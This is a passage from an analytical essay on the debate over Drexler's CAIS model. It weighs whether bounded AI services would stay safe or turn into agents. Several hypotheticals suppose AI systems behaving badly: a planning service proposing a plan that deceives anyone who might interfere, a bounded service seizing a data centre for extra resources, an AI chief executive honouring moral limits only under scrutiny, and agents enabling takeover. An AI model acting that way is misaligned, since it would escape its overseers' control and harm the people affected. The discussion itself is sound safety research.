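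Drexler's point about hidden machinery is a good answer to anyone who thinks an agent's abilities need no underlying machinery. It is a weaker answer to Shah, who agreed that agents hide their machinery but still expected integrated systems to win, because training finds better machinery than engineers would have designed. Ngo likewise allowed that an AGI might well be modular inside, but he objected to requiring that people specify the modules, or even understand them. Without that requirement, he pointed out, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the brain would be no safer.

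### Tasks that do not come apart

Ngo used his own post as an example of a task that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much else that he knew, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how to divide that kind of understanding among several services, or how a single service that had it would work with another that wrote the post.

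Drexler thinks worries like this mistakenly start by imagining a single mind with every ability, which makes a structured system look like that mind cut into pieces. Engineers instead start with components, joining one that recognises speech to another that interprets meaning to make something that takes spoken instructions. Drexler expects the same process to extend to designing and managing space transport, and to AI research. This describes fairly well how engineers have built complex products, but it does not explain how a collection of services would write Ngo's essay.

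Shah had a more direct reason for optimism. In iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, an AI system keeps breaking a hard question into easier ones until it can answer them, then combines the answers. If most hard thinking can be divided this way, jobs that seem to call for an agent may not need one. Shah gave the example of policing, where watching surveillance footage for people breaking rules is already a bounded task. He hoped the rest of the job, including dealing with threats that evade surveillance, could be broken down until none of the pieces looked like an agent. His optimism depended on whether hard thinking can be divided this way, which was an open research question. Ngo thought his own objection probably counted against amplification too, though less strongly, because amplification's intermediate steps need not make sense to people.

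Even if the work can be divided among services, Ngo expected those services to merge over time. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, building those faculties once, in a single system, would probably be more efficient. It would be more efficient still if that system could learn a new job as quickly as a person can, without retraining. Ngo thought that developers would by then have built the kind of AGI that people were already worried about.

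Drexler's model can accommodate some of this. He notes that certain tasks, such as applying the principles of physics, recur across many domains, and he counts the reuse of well-tested components as an advantage of building systems from parts. A shared faculty can therefore be a component that many services use. The quick learner is harder to accommodate, because much of Drexler's safety argument depends on keeping the learning process separate from the product that does the work.

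Matthew Barnett illustrated the argument about sharing with hypothetical costs in a 2023 post, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. Barnett agreed with many parts of the report, but thought it had missed foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. Suppose automating any one task, such as translation or driving, costs $1 trillion when developers start from scratch. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and companies will work through them slowly, beginning with the most profitable. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Companies can therefore automate almost nothing until the general model exists, but soon afterwards they can automate almost any task. Barnett calls this one big "lump" of innovation and contrasts it with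 the view of Hanson, whose *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) assessed Drexler's model through the economics of firms.

Barnett also gave a reason specialised systems might survive. A general model costs more to run than a smaller one, so a company that wants only translations will adapt the model and then compress it as far as acceptable results allow. A system that does a chief executive's job might be worth keeping as general as possible. On this account, specialisation comes at the end of development, as a way of saving money, whereas Drexler expected developers to start with specialised parts and build breadth out of them.

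### The component that combines the others

Even with a full set of bounded, effective modules, something would still have to combine them. Ngo imagined an overseer, a service trained to put modules together for whatever task comes up. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman skill at planning. Because complex plans take time to carry out and have to be monitored, its training would probably require episodes of any length. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other modules to pursue that goal. Ngo accepted that developers could keep many services bounded and short-sighted, but found this much less clear for a service that directs the rest.

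Ngo guessed that Drexler would describe the overseer itself as a collection of bounded services, and Shah said in the comments that he would argue the same. This fits the report, in which Drexler treats configuring, monitoring and upgrading other systems as bounded jobs and says that fully developed services would include one that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface. Ngo said that if the overseer is a collection of services, the real disagreement is about how well it would compete with a unified one, which is again the problem of decomposition.

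But the problem is harder here than it was for the essay, because when many bounded services share the oversight of a project that lasts for years, something has to pass the project's purpose from one service to the next and decide when that purpose should change. In Drexler's model, people do much of this. Ngo and Gwern both doubted that people would keep doing so for long.

### Gwern's two arguments

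Gwern wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016 as a reply to proposals like Karnofsky's, and readers of Drexler's report often cited it as a reply to him too. It has one argument about intelligence and another about competition.

The argument about intelligence is that being able to act makes a system better at thinking. A system gets more out of the same resources if it can choose which data to learn from, which part of an image to examine closely, how long to compute, and when to consult an outside database. Gwern gives an example from statistics, where a trial with a fixed sample has to run to the end, but an experimenter who checks results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of that sample. There is also a short proof. An agent can always choose only to report its answers, as a tool does, so the best agent can match the best tool everywhere and beat it wherever acting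 helps. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

When a commenter brought up the essay in 2019, Shah replied that Drexler's services would get much of the same benefit as an agent that can improve its own thinking, because separate services would improve them. He still agreed with the essay's conclusion, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

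Part of the disagreement comes from the word "agent". A system that decides which part of an X-ray to examine next is an agent in Gwern's sense, but it is also a service in Drexler's if the job has limits and the system stops when it is done. Shah made a similar point about factory robots, which act in the physical world and are plainly services. Gwern's argument is therefore strong against tools that only calculate and display results, the kind Karnofsky had in mind, but it does not show that the systems that outperform them will have goals beyond the job.

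The argument about competition is that customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for directions would rather reach the destination without having to drive. Putting a person between the advice and the result also adds delay. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process can never save more time than that step used to take. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision of a share-trading program, the firm can at best double its speed by improving the program.

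Gwern uses chess to argue that human supervision can also lose most of its value. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and contributed by choosing among the moves it suggested. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

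Ngo expected the same in business, where a company would have no reason to keep a chief executive who could not improve on an AI system's advice. Shah thought people would stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had cured cancer or ended global poverty. He argued that people are cautious, and that someone who only has to check that advice makes sense need not slow things down much, just as a driver can follow Google Maps while making sure it isn't directing them onto a closed road. Ngo replied that such a person would have the role of a board of directors, able to stop the AI while it ran the company.

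### The price of checking

McCluskey considered how much human control might delay a cure for cancer. If people simply told an AI system to cure cancer, it might misjudge what they would approve of and freeze the patients or copy their minds into computers. As McCluskey understood him, Drexler wants people to break the project into narrower goals, with substantial help from AI. They could then confirm that each goal was compatible with human welfare and reject any that were too hard to evaluate. McCluskey guessed that these checks, which an agent would skip, might delay the cure by hours or by months, and expected most people to find such a delay reasonable in exchange for less risk. McCluskey had not thought of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but found this one "close enough to be unsettling".

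The delay takes up a larger share of the project's total time if machines keep getting faster and people do not. The numbers in the table are illustrative and are based on the assumptions that the machine work on a cure takes 24 months at first, human checks take 2 months in total, and the checks cannot overlap with the work.

| Speed of the machines | Machine work | Human checks | Total | Extra time compared with no checks |
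|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 24 months | 2 months | 26 months | 8% |
| 10 times faster | 2.4 months | 2 months | 4.4 months | 83% |
| 100 times faster | 0.24 months | 2 months | 2.24 months | 833% |

If the machine work takes M months and the checks take H months, the supervised project takes 1 + H/M times as long as the unsupervised one, and that ratio grows without limit as M shrinks. The supervised project can never take less than two months, so improving the machines can make it at most 13 times as fast as it was at the start.

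The patients wait the same two extra months in every row, so the percentage hardly matters to them. It matters a great deal to somebody in a race. Readers of McCluskey's review suggested high-speed share trading and military AI, where acting second can mean losing, as cases where people might hand control to an agent to avoid the delay.

The calculation also assumes that checking never gets faster. Drexler expects AI systems to help with criticism and monitoring, and he argues that people can guide basic AI research from outside its central loop, because the research results don't have to affect the world directly. If better tools cut the checks from two months to ten hours, the fastest machines in the table, which need about a week, would be slowed by only about 6%. But a person who approves a superhuman plan for curing cancer after ten hours is relying heavily on other AI systems' assessments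 and getting close to the position of Ngo's board of directors.

### Whether integrated systems would have long-term goals

Shah supported Drexler on the question of goals, arguing that all the techniques then in use produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that it was quite unclear how anyone would use them to produce something else. Drexler added in the emails that a system can work on a bounded task with any degree of flexibility, and draw on any amount of knowledge, without becoming dangerous as a result. Shah agreed that the optimisation in existing machine learning was very focused on the task. An opaque, tightly integrated network might therefore still behave like a service.

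Ngo was less confident, partly because of evolution. Human intelligence, the only general intelligence we know of, comes in individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Many researchers hoped to reach AGI by training agents in simulated worlds, which is somewhat like how humans evolved. Shah thought the history of technology was a better guide than evolution. Ngo answered that no past technology had been a distributed system able to do every human task, so that history did not support Drexler's view either. Another commenter pointed out that the result of a search depends on what is selected for. Evolution produced agents by selecting for reproduction, but AI researchers select programs that make money or impress other researchers, which might lead to services instead.

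Alexander's three doubts in *Book Review* concern ways agency might arise without anyone intending it. For instance, systems trained in simulated worlds might develop human-like drives that their designers do not recognise. In a section on this kind of training, Drexler argues that open-ended learning can build skills for bounded tasks, and that human-like competence does not imply human-like goals, though he grants that the training brings its own risks. Another of Alexander's doubts is whether systems that direct their own attention would win in the end. Gwern's essay amounts to a yes, with many examples from neural networks, but it does not address Drexler's distinction between bounded and open-ended goals.

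Ngo thought long-term goals could themselves be a competitive advantage, because an agent that has them has a reason to improve itself. Services improve only as far as people instruct them to, and people are cautious and slow. He imagined the first half of Drexler's forecast coming true, with AI at work in every industry but still unable to do fundamental research. Meanwhile, people would keep developing agents, which would eventually overtake the services. McCluskey suggested treating it as a warning if developers found they had to give their systems broad goals to compete, since that would be a clear sign that something was wrong with Drexler's model.

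### Cars, general models and teams of agents

McCluskey also proposed a test of modularity. A self-driving car should have more than ten independently trained machine-learning modules in its main driving software if Drexler was broadly right, and fewer if he was wrong about modularity. McCluskey looked for evidence in 2019 and found no clear answer. Development since then has mostly supported Shah's view. In early 2024, Tesla began replacing its hand-written code for driving on city streets with a single neural network trained end to end. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in December 2025 that it can train the main parts of its system together while still having them output explicit descriptions of objects and roads that help to check the car's decisions. Parts trained together are not independent, so Waymo's approach scores badly on McCluskey's test even though it keeps some of the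 transparency that Drexler wanted from separate parts. The test also reveals little about a system's goals, because a network that only drives a car is a service by Drexler's definition, however its makers trained it.

General-purpose models have done much better against specialised ones than Drexler expected, and one model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett and a critic argued in 2023 over what this implied, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. The critic thought GPT-4 was already closer to a unified agent than readers of the report would have expected. The critic argued that all its copies had the same memories and largely the same values, and saw nothing that would divide them into rival factions. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was very general and not very modular, but argued that its copies did not plot together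 to achieve long-term goals. Barnett called it "just a bounded service", as Drexler had predicted.

Barnett's reply is weaker now that companies sell models as agents that can work for long periods on their own. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that laboratories are deliberately making them into agents because users want it. By late 2026, laboratories had also obtained major mathematical results by setting thousands of agents to work on one problem. Teams of copies of one general model look like the critic's prediction, but they divide up a task and disband when it is finished, as Drexler's services would. Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025) stresses this temporary quality, describing systems that may use dozens of specialised models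 for brief tasks with "no persistent, unified entity". How far that description holds will depend partly on the length of the tasks, because an agent with a month's work, unlike Drexler's translator, needs to keep running for the month.

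## Would a world of AI services be safe?

Several readers thought a world full of AI services would be dangerous even if services could compete with unified agents, and some of their reasons had nothing to do with agents. Under the heading "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler's report lists misuse, unintended agents, and services that help one person but threaten another's job, privacy or military security. Better engineering will not settle conflicts of this last kind, because both people may have legitimate interests. At EA Global in 2018, somebody asked Drexler whether people could trust Google and Facebook to get alignment right. He replied that he trusted Google more than Facebook, but that he worried less about whether such organisations would align their AI than about whether their own aims were good for everyone else.

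### Weaknesses in people

Wei Dai's complaint that the report says too little about weaknesses in human values and judgement bears on what developers choose to build. If the remaining danger lies in what people do with AI, a developer can decide that building one more service does no harm, reasoning that services will be comprehensive anyway and that deciding how to use them is somebody else's job.

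The report does analyse one way AI could exploit human weakness, by giving advice. Suppose an AI adviser proposes a plan that is worth V if the client carries it out and nothing otherwise, and the client accepts it with probability p. If developers train the adviser to produce results, its expected score is p × V, and it can raise that score by making the plan more persuasive, for instance by playing down the risks. If they score it only on how well accepted plans turn out, its expected score is V, which doesn't depend on p, so the adviser has no incentive to manipulate the client.

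Drexler adds that the market may not reward honest advice. When developers compete for customers, the most popular advice wins, and it will often be harmful, much as news stories written to attract attention are often false. Here he expects the leading concern to be people who use AI to deceive on a large scale for profit or power. Wei Dai worries that even honest advice may lead people into circumstances so new that they can no longer work out from their values what to want.

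Shah had suggested services that would point out people's blind spots, or warn them when a plan closed off future options. Wei Dai asked how anyone would build these. Dai argued that there are few historical examples from which a system could learn how a radically new technology will affect society, and that a narrow system would probably miss whatever was new about it. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have created many of the risky technologies, and the world would probably have moved past separate services. Shah replied only that AI systems generally manage more complex tasks every year.

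### Which services come first

Shah compared the growth of services to the tree of questions in iterated amplification, with a hard task at the top and existing services at the bottom. At any time, people can build perhaps one or two levels above what they already have. Wei Dai accepted this picture but found it worrying, and Shah agreed. They thought services crucial to safety might appear only high in the tree, or not at all, and that it would be hard to restrict access to the lower ones in the meantime.

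Wei Dai developed the argument in a comment on Ngo's post. Many services that increase risk need only solve technical problems, whereas many that reduce it, especially those that would protect people from their own errors, seem to need general reasoning. For example, a program could design proteins without understanding politics, but it would need that understanding to predict how protein design will change society. The dangerous services would therefore tend to be developed first. Wei Dai concluded that CAIS was "actually quite unsafe, and hard to make safe", whereas a unified agent, though highly unsafe by default, might be made safe through research.

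This reverses the usual reason for liking Drexler's proposal. Ngo's post originally ended by suggesting that researchers look for ways to make CAIS more likely. Wei Dai objected to doing this before people better understood the order of arrival, and Ngo withdrew the suggestion, calling it shallowly analysed.

Wei Dai presented the ordering as an intuition, and it probably varies by field. Some protective work is narrow and technical. Drexler mentions operating systems that already come with mathematical proofs of security, and AI can help write such proofs without understanding society. The argument is more convincing for the human weaknesses that Wei Dai cared about most. Wei Dai also thought nobody could work out the order far in advance, so predictions about whether CAIS would be safe needed very wide error bars until late in its development.

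### The period of unopposed preparation

Drexler accepts that somebody will probably build a dangerous agent one day, and section 32 of the report explains how the world might withstand it. Before any such agent exists, people would use superintelligent services to design attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulation, using assumptions that favour the attackers but giving the defenders far more resources. They would then build defences with an ample margin of safety, monitor the physical capabilities of anyone they could not trust, and intervene against threats.

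An agent that appeared in this world might be extremely intelligent without being especially powerful. In Bostrom's sense, an agent has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking or strategy only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of everyone else. Drexler argues that no new agent would do so in a world that had prepared, and he calls this preparation "unopposed".

Wei Dai asked why there would be a quiet period before agents arrived. Once superintelligent services existed, somebody could connect a few of them to make an agent, or use them to design one, so agents would arrive almost as soon as the services did. Drexler argues that nobody would have a compelling reason to build an agent, but Wei Dai thought the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be reason enough for many people.

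Answering as he thought Drexler would, Shah suggested that an attempt to take over the world with an agent would fail because the agent would not be much more capable than everybody else's services. Shah himself disagreed with that premise. Somebody might also try to take over the world with services alone, but Shah thought Drexler was arguing only about accidents with agents.

Wei Dai doubted that Drexler thought agents would be no stronger than services. If that were so, ordinary police and armies equipped with services could deal with agents, and the report would not need a special plan. Wei Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected agents to arrive later than CAIS because, as Drexler writes, agents require "conceptual breakthroughs" and CAIS does not, but Wei Dai questioned why agents would require them.

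Shah relied on his own point that existing techniques did not produce very long-term planning, and he thought connecting bounded services would not produce it either. He imagined a plan maker that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan executor that reads the plan and carries out the next step. Both are services, and together they are generally intelligent, but Shah thought the pair would have no reason to acquire power or protect itself.

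Wei Dai then asked what would happen if somebody told the plan maker to cure cancer. A one-hour limit would not stop it from proposing a plan that caused human extinction and deceived anybody who might interfere. A person could read the plan and reject it, but somebody in a hurry to build an agent would skip that step and send the plan straight to the executor.

Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". He now said that power-seeking could still occur, but it would be "one level up", in the plan instead of the service that wrote it. He felt this was easier to deal with, because people can inspect a plan and ask for one that interprets their request sensibly instead of literally. He admitted he could not really say why it was a different kind of problem.

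Wei Dai asked whether this was an important point that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed that it was important and that the arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone, but he thought the report did contain some, in unfamiliar language, and listed six places to look. Wei Dai replied that most of them showed only that agents would not come before services, which left open whether they would come later. The one exception was a remark that an agent's abilities must be integrated into a single system. Wei Dai could not see why integration should be hard when somebody could connect a plan maker to a plan executor and connect both to the internet.

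Shah thought Drexler would not call the resulting system an AGI agent, because nobody had trained it as a whole to pursue one long-term goal. It would do whatever people asked and produce plans they could read. Shah granted that this did not clearly solve any major problem. McCluskey presumed that publicly available services would be too weak to make an agent. A combination of a robotic car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover did not sound dangerous to McCluskey, who still wanted better evidence than a few minutes of looking for risks and finding none.

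The exchange never established that there would be a quiet period. Shah's definition helps defend the claim that a unified agent in the strict sense would need a breakthrough, but the argument in section 32 requires a delay before anyone can assemble a dangerous system, whether or not it meets that definition. Later events support Wei Dai's view of how easy the assembly is. In 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, hobbyists were running it in loops that wrote a plan, carried out a step on the internet and then revised the plan. These systems worked badly, mostly because of the model's limitations, and models have since improved.

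### A limit on time and a limit on utility

A related dispute was about what a bounded service would do if it could become more powerful. Shah had argued that a service could be rational, in the sense of maximising expected utility, as long as its utility function was bounded. Ngo asked whether such a service would seize many more resources if it realised they would help with its task. A service that didn't seize them would not be maximising its utility, but one that did seemed unsafe and hardly fitted Drexler's definition of a service as something that uses bounded resources.

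Shah answered that the service would seize the resources, but he hoped it would have no way to seize and use a large amount of them before its time ran out. He explained that he meant a limit on time, not on how high the utility could go.

A system could have a utility of 1 if it has made a hundred paperclips and 0 if it has not, but it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. If extra cameras and computers would raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, they would add 0.009 to its expected utility. With no deadline, the system would have a reason to acquire them even if that took a century.

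Suppose a system's objective covers only the next T hours. Seizing a data centre would take it s hours and add g to its score for each hour it then used the machines. Ignoring any downsides, the gain is g × (T − s) if s is less than T, and zero otherwise. For example, a system with a one-hour task would gain nothing from a seizure that takes three hours.

This protection weakens as systems improve and as tasks get longer. If a more capable system could seize the data centre in ten minutes, the same one-hour task would leave it fifty minutes to use the machines. Shah's hope therefore depends on how long it takes to gain power, as well as on how developers design services. As Wei Dai pointed out with the cure for cancer, a planning service given only a short time to think can still produce a plan that takes a long time to carry out.

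### Removing people from decisions

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues that competition could turn a system of services into an agent even if nobody set out to build one. He expects companies to remove executives who cannot improve on an AI system's advice. The narrow systems that give the advice and carry it out would then consolidate into one system that makes decisions and acts on them. Its owners might well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

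In the report, Drexler is more confident that people will stay in charge. He expects machines to take over "tactical" decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, where speed is critical. Strategic decisions allow more time. The United States, for example, has spent decades working out and revising its plans for an immediate nuclear counterstrike. A leader in a hurry could still choose from options that AI systems suggest. In the 2018 talk, Drexler imagined a military commander asking for several plans with different trade-offs between the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion. He thought such people would not want to hand their power to a system that guessed what they wanted.

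Tactical decisions alone can do a lot of damage. A reader of McCluskey's review mentioned the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators thought trading programs running without human supervision had contributed to the crash, while others credited the same programs with the quick recovery.

Drexler also allows an exception for strategy. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, perhaps because more powerful people have lost trust in them. This fairly describes a board dismissing a chief executive, which is the case Ngo had in mind. The owners can remove an executive who wants to stay in charge if they believe a rival company is doing better without one.

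Shah raised this possibility himself, but still thought a human check need not slow a company much, especially if other services helped with it. He accepted that there might be no time for such a check in surgery and combat.

Ngo, who had compared the person doing the checking to a board of directors, thought chief executives were already the people most like maximisers. They have a clear measure of success, and their decisions can take a company into new countries, influence politics or transform the lives of its employees. The job is nearly all thinking, so advising a chief executive is almost as hard as being one. Ngo also doubted that anyone could tell whether an AI that did the job well cared about moral limits or kept to them only while public opinion required it.

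Shah agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but thought society had significant control over human chief executives, at least compared with the control people imagined having over a superintelligent agent. His reply addresses the drawbacks of keeping a person involved fairly well, but gives less reason to think that the person would notice a problem or that the owners would listen.

### An unclear boundary, and who arrives first

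Reviewing the report, McCluskey found Drexler's picture reassuring compared with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but wanted more reassurance than it gave. One reason was that the model's safety depends on a distinction between narrow and broad goals that is hard to state. Software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its previous state clearly has a narrow goal, while a system designed to maximise a company's share price clearly has a broad one. Much useful software is harder to classify because it has to remember things between jobs. McCluskey was unsure where to put Siri and Alexa, whose makers have some incentive to give them goals that extend well into the future, so that they adapt better to each customer.

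Drexler concedes there is "no bright line" here, but McCluskey had a strong intuition that machine-learning developers could explain the distinction to one another well enough to classify the cases that mattered. Even so, McCluskey did not consider CAIS close to "idiot-proof". It relies on experts who know how far to trust a system's estimates of what people would approve of, and are willing and able to restrict access to the riskier services.

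McCluskey also doubted whether responsible organisations would be the first to develop CAIS. A large company might be satisfied with the rapid progress that services offered, so even moderate concern about risk could keep it from building agents. A poorly funded start-up or a lone programmer might prefer to take the risk. McCluskey would have felt safer if human-level AI needed expensive hardware, but Drexler's estimate that existing supercomputers match the brain's computing power suggested that many organisations could afford it. Human-level AI might still require more components than a small group could build, though McCluskey did not like relying on that.

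Drexler had earlier worked on nanotechnology, where he proposed factories in place of self-copying machines. McCluskey thought most nanotechnology developers would clearly have preferred the factories, because they were safer and had few disadvantages. With AI, nobody could yet tell whether agents would have benefits that developers would be reluctant to give up.

### Deterrence and its price

Another commenter on McCluskey's review had watched a video of Drexler arguing that powerful actors with access to CAIS would not try to take over the world, because others would stop them. Anyone who tried would have to overthrow the government of China, for instance, and China would respond. The commenter thought this kind of deterrence could fail even if nobody built an agent.

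One commenter argued that safety depends first on the great powers advancing together. Suppose the United States discovered a much better way to run neural networks and kept it secret. Other countries might steal its software but would lack the hardware to run it, and the United States could act with relative impunity. Even if countries had equal capabilities, CAIS might advise each government that whoever attacked first was certain to win. Or a second government might be able to stop the first only by taking over the world itself, at least for a time. The commenter also asked where to draw the line on aggression, since many disruptive acts fall well short of world domination.

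The report supports the first of these worries. Drexler writes that automated AI research could give the leading developer a wide lead over the next, and that this lead could bring a decisive advantage. But section 32 relies more on defence than on deterrence. Drexler notes that deterrence requires offensive weapons, which make other countries feel less safe and encourage arms races, and he hopes that AI could make purely defensive systems strong enough to replace deterrence. For that to work, the defenders must be far stronger than anybody they might have to stop. This raises the commenter's final objection, that if only a few people have full access to CAIS, everyone else will live under rulers they have no chance of overthrowing.

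Charlie Steiner's main objection to the model was that keeping a world of AI services stable would probably require repressive control. Steiner (2022) made this argument in *Take 6*, subtitled "CAIS is actually Orwellian", the 7 December instalment of *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short daily opinion pieces. Steiner considered it old news that Drexler had been wrong to predict that agents would have no advantages, but thought that not everyone knew what stability would require. Steiner argued that people would probably have to lose their current freedom to build AI systems, along with unfiltered access to superintelligent services, because a single hostile user might do enormous damage. The people already in power would control the services and use them to preserve the existing order. Steiner called the result "a totalitarian police state", but still preferred it to being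 turned into paperclips.

Steiner saw a similar argument in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also from 2019, and considered some objections. People might refuse to support such a state, but its rulers would have technology that made refusal difficult. The rulers might also fail to act in time, and Steiner thought existing elites had made only feeble efforts to protect their position in this way.

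One reader asked why the charge applied to CAIS in particular, since any system for preventing people from building rogue AI seemed to imply the same thing. Steiner conceded that it was "not very specific", but said it had not been obvious. Another reader argued that a world of services need not be Orwellian. Governments, on this view, would have to keep most AI-controlled weapons in the hands of restricted systems, but people could safely have personal assistants of human-level intelligence as long as the assistants could not obtain the resources to become more powerful.

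Drexler does ask for continuous surveillance and for measures that work regardless of what hostile actors want. He also expects well-designed security to need milder interventions than crude security, and thinks people would prefer unobtrusive security. But he calls the services "impartial" without explaining who would run them, and deliberately sets aside questions about what people would want and how the world would get there. Steiner answers those questions pessimistically, and the report offers little to counter him.

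### The chances of coordination

In his post, Ngo assumed that somebody would eventually build unified agents and that people are too bad at global coordination to prevent it. Shah replied that if services arrived long enough before such agents, people could use them to build global systems for controlling new agents, much as governments control most people now. Ngo considered this unlikely. He argued that it would require both powerful services and very good coordination, and that if services turned out not to be very dangerous, people would probably decide that those who had warned about AI were wrong.

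When asked how likely this outcome was, Shah suggested "maybe something like 5%". He called the number completely made up, and especially meaningless because he had no concrete idea of what would count as CAIS or as good coordination. The estimate is therefore poor evidence about the future, but it shows that one of Drexler's more sympathetic readers did not expect this outcome.

The two also disagreed about what researchers should do. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argued that the larger risk usually deserves more attention. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, whereas cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. He later added that if agents were ten times as dangerous as services, they would be the greater threat if the chance of anyone building them was above 10%. Shah accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion, because by his count one person was working on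 CAIS and tens to hundreds were working on agents. Someone could therefore want more work on CAIS without thinking it the most important scenario. He also thought that some ways of controlling an agent, such as confining it or having a strong AI system supervise it, were much more likely to work in a world that already had comprehensive services.

### Which dangers require an agent?

The dispute over unopposed preparation matters most if somebody can build an AI system that pursues its own goals or carries out a ruthless plan without supervision. Ngo's corporate maximiser and the service that seizes a data centre are dangerous because they are systems of this kind. McCluskey's worry about the unclear boundary also concerns such systems, as does the worry about reckless developers, who are dangerous mainly because they might gamble on an agent. Most of these dangers shrink if Drexler is right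 that services can stay bounded and still compete.

Wei Dai's other two objections would remain. People can misjudge what they want even with perfectly obedient services, and a narrow tool can do harm before anyone has built the services that would limit it. Deterrence between governments can fail even if their AI systems follow orders exactly. Steiner's police state could also arise without an AI agent, because fear of what somebody might build would be enough to justify the surveillance. Making services more reliably obedient would do little about these dangers and could make the police state worse.

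## Does the economics of firms support the services picture?

In his review of 14 February 2019, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson treated the dispute between Drexler and his critics as a version of the old question in economics of why a modern economy has many firms instead of a few enormous ones. He mostly sided with Drexler. He thought the critics were predicting for AI roughly what Marx and Engels had predicted for capitalism, and that they paid too little attention to whatever had kept firms from growing without limit.

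### Lumpy innovation and lumpy tasks

Hanson had argued for over a decade, at first against his co-blogger Yudkowsky, that a small AI project was unlikely to suddenly improve itself and take over the world. He reasoned that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, so a single insight seldom puts one team far ahead of everybody else.

Hanson gave some evidence in an interview that September, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. If a few breakthroughs accounted for most research progress, a few papers should collect most of the citations, but in every field the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. Similarly, the best locomotives improved from about 1800 without any single jump making up much of the overall gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous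 70 years of computing.

Drexler's claim is about tasks. A task is lumpy, in Hanson's sense, if splitting it among several services would be much less efficient than having one service do it. Innovation can be smooth while tasks are lumpy, for example if one general system does nearly every job but improves only slightly each month. Or a single discovery might suddenly improve thousands of narrow services, which would make innovation lumpy but leave the tasks separate.

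Hanson's evidence about citations and locomotives therefore gives Drexler little direct help. Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, would connect the two claims. He argued that most of the value of ordinary tools lies in the more specific ones, and saw no reason to expect intelligence to be different. General-purpose language models have since made that harder to believe. They have also arrived much faster than Hanson's view of progress suggested, since he thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. But even Barnett, who expected general models to produce one big lump of automation, noted in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that generality had risen step by step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

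### The firms that Marx expected

Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that would run nearly everything. Hanson compared this to the fear that a few powerful AGI agents with opaque values might take over the world. He observed that people worry less about an economy of small firms, because the actions of such firms seem easier to see and competition seems to constrain them.

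Hanson quoted Shah, Ngo and McCluskey at length and found that they agreed with Drexler that the inside of a service is harder to see and control than the interfaces between services. They disagreed with Drexler about efficiency, because they expected some services to cover such a wide range of tasks that splitting them up would be too inefficient. Hanson counted efficiencies of scale among the standard reasons people fear giant firms, though there are others, including collusion and the corruption of governments.

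Hanson complained that people concerned with AI risk treated the history of business and software as largely irrelevant. He argued that people had greatly overestimated how easily huge firms would form, and that novice programmers still overestimate how easily they can build a large system without much internal structure. He accepted that machine-learning systems had less visible structure than the systems they replaced. But he thought it a "vast exaggeration" to conclude that much larger systems would also have little structure, because throughout history some kinds of technology have become more integrated and others less, with no apparent overall trend.

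McCluskey considered whether bias might explain the resistance to Drexler. Decentralised systems are hard to picture, and people often seem to need a great deal of evidence, such as the collapse of communism, before they accept that markets work. Perhaps they underestimated a system of AI services for the same reason. McCluskey had little confidence in this explanation, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not seem especially prone to underestimate markets. Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to give much weight to how well two particular people resist bias, and he had a point, since the report had other critics too. But bias among the critics would only be a reason to recheck their arguments, and would not show that services would be competitive.

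The comparison with Marx has a similar limit. It shows that a forecast based on economies of scale can fail. Whether a similar forecast about AI fails depends on what stopped firms from growing and whether that would also stop an AI system.

### Make or buy

The usual account begins with Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the work. A firm avoids some of these costs by directing its own employees. But running a large organisation also has costs, so a firm tends to stop growing when buying the next task from outside becomes cheaper than doing it inside.

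Economists call this choice "make or buy". Hanson summarised the findings as favouring "make" for work that needs close coordination with a firm's central decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which he said is why most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

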